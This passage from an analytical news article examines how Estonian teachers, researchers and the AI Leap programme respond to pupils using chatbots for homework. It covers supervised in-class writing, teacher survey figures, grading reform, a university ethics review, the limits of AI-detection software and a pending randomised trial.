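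This could matter for Kallas's argument even though Harno's aim is to save time and improve consistency. Examinations that test analysis need long answers, which are slow to mark. If AI made reliable marking faster, Harno could set more questions that require them. The risk is that Harno would favour the kinds of question the software marks best.

### The limit on tests

Kallas's ministry defended dropping the weekly limit on tests by saying that the rule was pointless and schools weren't following it, according to ERR News' *Start of school day reform likely to be postponed*. Eurydice explains that the wider regulation merged several older ones to reduce administrative work. AI was not among the stated reasons.

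The change may still make it easier for schools to respond to AI. If teachers replace essays written at home with supervised writing, pupils will spend more lessons producing work for a mark, and some of that work might have counted towards the old limit. Karl Erik Kirss, president of the Estonian School Student Councils' Union, objected that pupils could now face a test in every lesson on the same day. That is more likely if several teachers move written work into class at once without telling each other.

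## How Estonian teachers and researchers responded

Estonian teachers and researchers have mostly responded to the problem Kallas describes rather than to Kallas herself. Many agree that traditional homework no longer shows what a pupil has learned, but they disagree about the remedy. Some teachers of Estonian have settled on the simplest one, having pupils write in class without AI.

### Writing under the teacher's eye

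Õpetajate Leht's *Jürgen Rooste* (2026) reports a conversation between three of these teachers about AI in literature lessons, held at a literary festival on 12 September 2026. Kirsi Rannaste of Viimsi Gümnaasium said that for the past couple of years she had been wondering whether she was reading the pupil's work, a chatbot's or something in between. She thought the problem might have started earlier, because she hadn't known what to look for until she came across AI herself.

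Anu Kell, who teaches at two schools in Tallinn, now has her pupils do all their written work at school, in front of her. She said she had made the change to spare herself: "There is no point exhausting yourself by playing detective" (Daily Baltic's translation). Kallas opposes detection for much the same reason, but she would let pupils use AI for part of the assignment, whereas Kell keeps it out of the writing altogether. Kell compares AI to a stupid and rather nasty person who will lie to your face, and wants pupils to learn that they can't have their thinking done for them.

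Jürgen Rooste, a writer who teaches at Tabasalu Gümnaasium, said his experience was exactly the same. He sees almost no point in homework and none in written homework, though he allowed that some subjects may need practice at home. Most of his pupils don't even read a short story or poem he assigns, so the class has to read it together before discussing it. His 75-minute lessons leave some time for this, but a teacher with 45 minutes would have much less.

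This complicates Kallas's larger proposal that older pupils learn new material at home with AI and come to class ready to analyse it. Pupils who won't read a poem may not work through a list of prompts either, although some might find a chatbot more engaging than a textbook. Kell's approach works better with unprepared pupils, because a pupil who hasn't read the novel will struggle to write about it in front of her.

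Supervised writing also has drawbacks. A pupil has only the lesson to think of something to write, and can't abandon a bad draft and come back to it a week later. No one could write the upper secondary research paper this way.

Rooste also objected to how quickly schools had adopted AI. If it were a chemical, he said, laboratories would spend years testing it on puppies, but because it is computing, people immediately test it on live children. Kallas usually answers that pupils were already using AI and that waiting was risky too. That is a good reason for schools to do something, but a weaker one for starting in every upper secondary school at once. Estonia did so to give all pupils the same access, according to Apolitical's *AI Leap*.

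Mathematics teachers have similar doubts about homework. For *TI-Hüppe programmi rakendumine gümnaasiumi matemaatikaõpetajate praktikas*, a master's thesis at the University of Tartu, Kivi (2026) interviewed seven upper secondary mathematics teachers in March and April 2026. One described walking around the classroom and seeing neatly completed exercises without knowing whether the pupils, ChatGPT or Photomath, an app that solves photographed problems, had done them. Another said that homework was pointless because pupils copied it from a friend or a phone, and that only tests worked. That teacher also asks pupils whether they used a phone and has them solve the problem on the spot, much as Kallas has her students defend their outlines.

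The seven mathematics teachers were volunteers, and none came from Tallinn, so they can't represent the profession. But their subject shows why Kell's solution doesn't suit everyone. A literature teacher can have students write an essay in class instead of at home, but if a mathematics teacher gives up homework, students lose the practice it was meant to provide unless they also do that in lessons.

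### What teachers have changed

AI Leap surveyed 1,117 teachers in November and December 2025 and 880 in April and May 2026, according to the programme's slides, TI-Hüpe (2026). Piret Oppi, its programme manager, put the spring figure at nearly 800 in Õpetajate Leht, and wrote that 95% of them had used AI in their work. The two counts may differ because some teachers didn't finish the questionnaire. The slides show these changes in teachers' practice:

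| Teachers who had | Autumn 2025 | Spring 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Changed homework because of AI | 66% | 71% |
| Directed pupils to use AI applications | 64% | 68% |
| Changed how they give feedback | 43% | 48% |
| Changed their assessment system | 29% | 31% |

Most teachers had changed their homework, but fewer than a third had changed how they assess. At least 40% had therefore changed homework but not assessment. One likely reason is that teachers can change homework on their own, while the school sets the grading rules.

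The homework figure doesn't measure whether teachers are following Kallas, because a teacher who hands out a list of prompts has changed her homework because of AI just as Kell has, who abolished hers. The survey reached fewer than one in five of the teachers in the programme, and those interested in AI were probably more likely to answer. The rises between autumn and spring are so small that they could come from a different mix of teachers answering each time.

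Oppi herself warned against reading too much into the 95%, because frequent use of AI doesn't make a teacher ready to teach with it. She wants tasks and assessment to show how a pupil reached an answer, including the pupil's questions, doubts and corrections. She argues that a teacher who marks only the answer may not know whether the pupil understood the problem. This is close to Kallas's argument, though Oppi puts more weight on teachers finding solutions together and less on individual teachers' mistakes.

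Helis Luks carried out interviews in five upper secondary schools as an intern at AI Leap. She wrote in Õpetajate Leht that teachers were much more sceptical than their pupils, and divided. Some were adapting their teaching to AI, while others were trying to preserve their existing methods and keep AI out of the classroom. Teachers also admitted that existing forms of assessment might no longer be suitable, since every pupil can use an ordinary chatbot.

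The widest gap she found was between schools whose leaders had embraced AI early and schools that had little to do with it. In most of the schools it was unclear when and how to use AI, and individual teachers often decided, so a pupil could encounter Kallas's approach in one lesson and Kell's in the next. The 11 teachers interviewed are too few to show how many teachers belong to each camp.

### Grades and what schools value

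The educational psychologist Grete Arro (2026) thinks the problem starts with grades. She argues that if schools punish mistakes and value grades over understanding, it is unsurprising that pupils use AI to produce flawless work. She traces Estonia's grading system to the early 19th-century Russian Empire and cites research suggesting that numerical grades don't promote deep learning or motivation. She is encouraged that assessment principles are under review.

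Arro does not want pupils to hand in anything they do at home. They would read, explore and take notes to prepare for the next lesson, with AI as a possible discussion partner, and then work on difficult problems together at school. She writes that time with other people "should not be wasted on AI". Her plan closely resembles Kallas's proposal to swap homework and classwork, and Arro compares it to a flipped classroom. But Kallas mainly blames the way teachers design tasks, and pupils can still be working for a grade even when a task is well designed.

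Her argument also shows a limit of Kell's solution. Supervised writing establishes who wrote the essay, but a pupil who cares only about the mark may memorise a chatbot's essay beforehand. Rooste's experience, however, is a problem for Arro. When he asks pupils to read a poem at home, they have nothing to hand in and no reason to cheat, but most don't read it. Removing the grade takes away one motive for using AI badly, but something else has to make pupils want to do the work.

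Birgy Lorenz, a senior researcher at Tallinn University of Technology, argues in Õpetajate Leht's *Õppejõu pilgu läbi* (2026) that people ask questions about AI in the wrong order. She writes that they ask which application to use, how to control AI and how to prove that pupils did their own work before they ask what education should value and what kind of person it should form. She thinks the questions about control are necessary but insufficient, so she is less dismissive of them than Kallas. In basic school, she would put basic digital skills and critical thinking first.

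Lorenz's order of questions would help a teacher decide between Kell's and Kallas's positions. If an essay is meant to practise building an argument in good Estonian, the pupil should probably write it without a chatbot. When the purpose is to plan a study, a chatbot's first outline may do little harm as long as the pupil can critique it.

### The ethics analysis and AI Leap's reply

A working group at the University of Tartu's Centre for Ethics examined AI Leap between January and June 2026, at the request of the programme's own foundation. The philosopher Margit Sutrop and the AI ethics specialist Katrin Laas-Mikko led the work, which drew on programme documents and interviews with key people involved. According to the summary on AI Leap's website, the group identified 12 risks, including one to academic integrity, and warned that the learning application could undermine both the reliability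 of assessment and the culture of honest learning.

The group was assessing AI Leap and its application, not Kallas's views on homework. These are separate issues because pupils can still have ordinary chatbots write their essays, so much of the threat to homework would remain if Estonia closed the application.

The group's first recommendation is to judge the application by whether it supports deep learning, the pupil's all-round development, teachers' professionalism and the goals of Estonian education. This would stop AI Leap from measuring its success by the number of accounts, but the recommendation includes no guidance for teachers on marking essays.

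AI Leap replied in a press release that Õpetajate Leht published on 17 September, saying it was already working to reduce several of the risks. It pointed to the application's teaching principles, teacher training, subject materials and learning groups in schools. Ivo Visak, who runs the programme, said the aim was to help teachers, pupils and parents make informed choices, including about when not to use AI. None of these measures is a new way to assess pupils, though they may help with assessment indirectly.

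The programme's chief operations officer, Laura Kalda, had said more about assessment to an Irish parliamentary committee in April. A member asked whether AI Leap had a process for checking that pupils' work was their own. Kalda replied that Estonia was "working towards a trust-based system", according to The Irish Times' *Educators should adopt trust-based approach to AI in schools, committee hears*. She said the programme assumes that everyone is using AI, and that pupils are responsible for learning what they need to and will have to present it at some point. She called using AI to get around this a form of cheating and said teachers should decide how to deal with it.

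Her version of trust therefore includes a check, but a later one. Pupils can let a chatbot write their essays all year, but they will eventually have to show what they know without it. This gives them a reason to learn, and teachers don't have to work out who used a chatbot. The weakness is that some sixteen-year-olds will find out only in the exam that they can't write an essay, a problem Kell would have noticed in September.

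### Can anyone recognise AI-written work?

Kell told the festival audience that AI was still remarkably bad at Estonian, which made its texts fairly easy to spot. It was worst on Estonian writers and books, where it produced nonsense that no normal pupil would write. But she recalled once suspecting a pupil of using AI and then being told that the pupil had written the text alone. She accepted that AI was developing and that teachers might no longer be able to identify it every time.

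Her experience is evidence that some AI-written work is easy to recognise, but she can't know how much she misses, because nobody tells her when she has failed to spot it. The signs she relies on may also disappear. AI Leap and the Institute of the Estonian Language are testing how well language models handle Estonian language and culture, and models that do well on those tests will make fewer of the mistakes that reveal pupils' use of AI.

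In the Estonian Human Development Report, Lorenz and Kaspar Kruup reject detection software, arguing that it can't avoid false positives and that relying on it damages trust between pupils and teachers. Suppose AI wrote 30 of 100 essays, and a fairly good detector catches 80% of those but wrongly flags 5% of the honest ones. It would flag 24 AI-written essays and three or four honest ones, so about one in eight of the accused pupils would be innocent. Teachers who judge by instinct would also accuse some innocent pupils.

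Kallas's ministry acted on this view on 19 March 2024, when it removed the AI detection module from StrikePlagiarism, a plagiarism checker that the University of Tartu had introduced that year, according to the university's *Using AI detection software*. It was following the advice of a working group it had set up. Two of the people involved, Kruup and Andres Karjus, published the group's case the same day under a title stating that the use of text generators cannot be detected.

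Kell thinks she can usually recognise AI-written Estonian, while the researchers think nobody can do it reliably enough to accuse a pupil. The disagreement is smaller in practice, because her way of working doesn't depend on who is right.

### Does studying at home with AI teach anything?

Some of the mathematics teachers Kivi interviewed recommended AI to pupils who were stuck, because it can explain a topic again at whatever level they ask for. But the teachers also saw pupils photograph a problem and copy out the solution without understanding it. One teacher mentioned Claude, another chatbot, using L'Hôpital's rule on a problem about derivatives. The rule comes from university mathematics, so a pupil could copy out a correct solution without being able to explain it.

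The teachers thought motivation accounted for much of the difference, which is a problem for any plan that relies on pupils studying alone. Lorenz and Kruup also say that AI mainly benefits pupils who can already direct their own learning. Prompt lists like those Kallas suggests might give other pupils more structure, but pupils can ignore them.

*AI may hinder students' performance* (Research in Estonia, 2025) describes a study by University of Tartu computer scientists of AI use among 231 students on an object-oriented programming course. The "may" is important because, if students who relied heavily on AI did worse, they could have already been struggling and asked for more help. The students were also learning programming at university, so the results may not apply to sixteen-year-olds learning history.

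The randomised trial that the University of Tartu is running with Stanford and OpenAI should provide better evidence on this point. The researchers are combining pupils' chat logs with standardised tests, and are tracking motivation, persistence, learning strategies and self-regulation. OpenAI's *Understanding AI and learning outcomes* explains that test scores alone show little about how students learn with AI, so the partners have developed measures for following learning over time. The trial is also meant to validate those measures.

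The trial includes more than 9,000 pupils according to AI Leap's slides, but OpenAI's *The Future Starts in This Room* describes a 12-month trial with roughly 20,000. The larger number may include everyone with access to the application. No results are known as of early December 2026. Apolitical expected findings before the end of the year, but AI Leap's slides show that it plans interim results for the 2026/27 school year and the main results for 2027/28.

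The trial may also have trouble finding an effect, because many pupils don't use the application. According to TI-Hüpe, 12,417 of the 19,674 invited pupils had opened an account by May 2026, and 5,705 used it in a month. Those users were 29% of the pupils invited, well below the half that Politico reported. In a survey of 182 pupils, the main complaint was that the application asks too many questions, and some thought ordinary ChatGPT was better. Mathematics teachers heard the same from their pupils. Even if the application helps the pupils who use it, the average effect across everyone offered it could be small.

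Even a clear positive result would apply only to AI Leap's application. It wouldn't show whether pupils learn from the ordinary chatbots many of them prefer, or whether Kell should allow AI in an essay.

### Who has time to redesign the tasks?

Kallas admits that redesign takes time. Lorenz thinks it is unrealistic to expect every teacher to be flexible, innovative and ready for AI at once. She writes that some people arrive at AI training unable to reset a password or upload a file, and that a tool that was free in spring may cost money or be blocked by autumn. The Centre for Ethics also lists heavier perceived workloads and fatigue with change among the risks.

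One mathematics teacher said that exercises which used to ask pupils to solve an equation now tend to be word problems, in which pupils have to set up the equation first. This makes them think about what the problem means, but a chatbot can set up the equation too. The same teacher had heard advice to set geometry problems because AI was bad at drawing, and pointed out that the whole upper secondary course can't be geometry. That advice was also bound to become outdated as AI improved, and teachers who design tasks around AI's current weaknesses will have to keep redesigning them.

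That teacher said AI Leap offered far too much material and too little time to use it. Another had tried one of its ready-made lessons only after someone wrote to remind her. Oppi accepts that teachers need time and argues that schools shouldn't leave each of them to experiment alone.

AI could give some of that time back. Teachers in AI Leap's survey reported saving an average of 1.8 hours a week, about 5% of a 35-hour week. AI could save more time on marking. According to OpenAI, whose tools the team used, one teacher told a team at a hackathon in Estonia that she spent an estimated 378 hours a year on marking, and the team built a prototype that it hoped would cut this to under 100. However, saving time on marking would not make lessons longer.

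Supervised writing is attractive partly because it needs little preparation. Kell can reuse her essay question from five years ago, as long as her pupils answer it in class.
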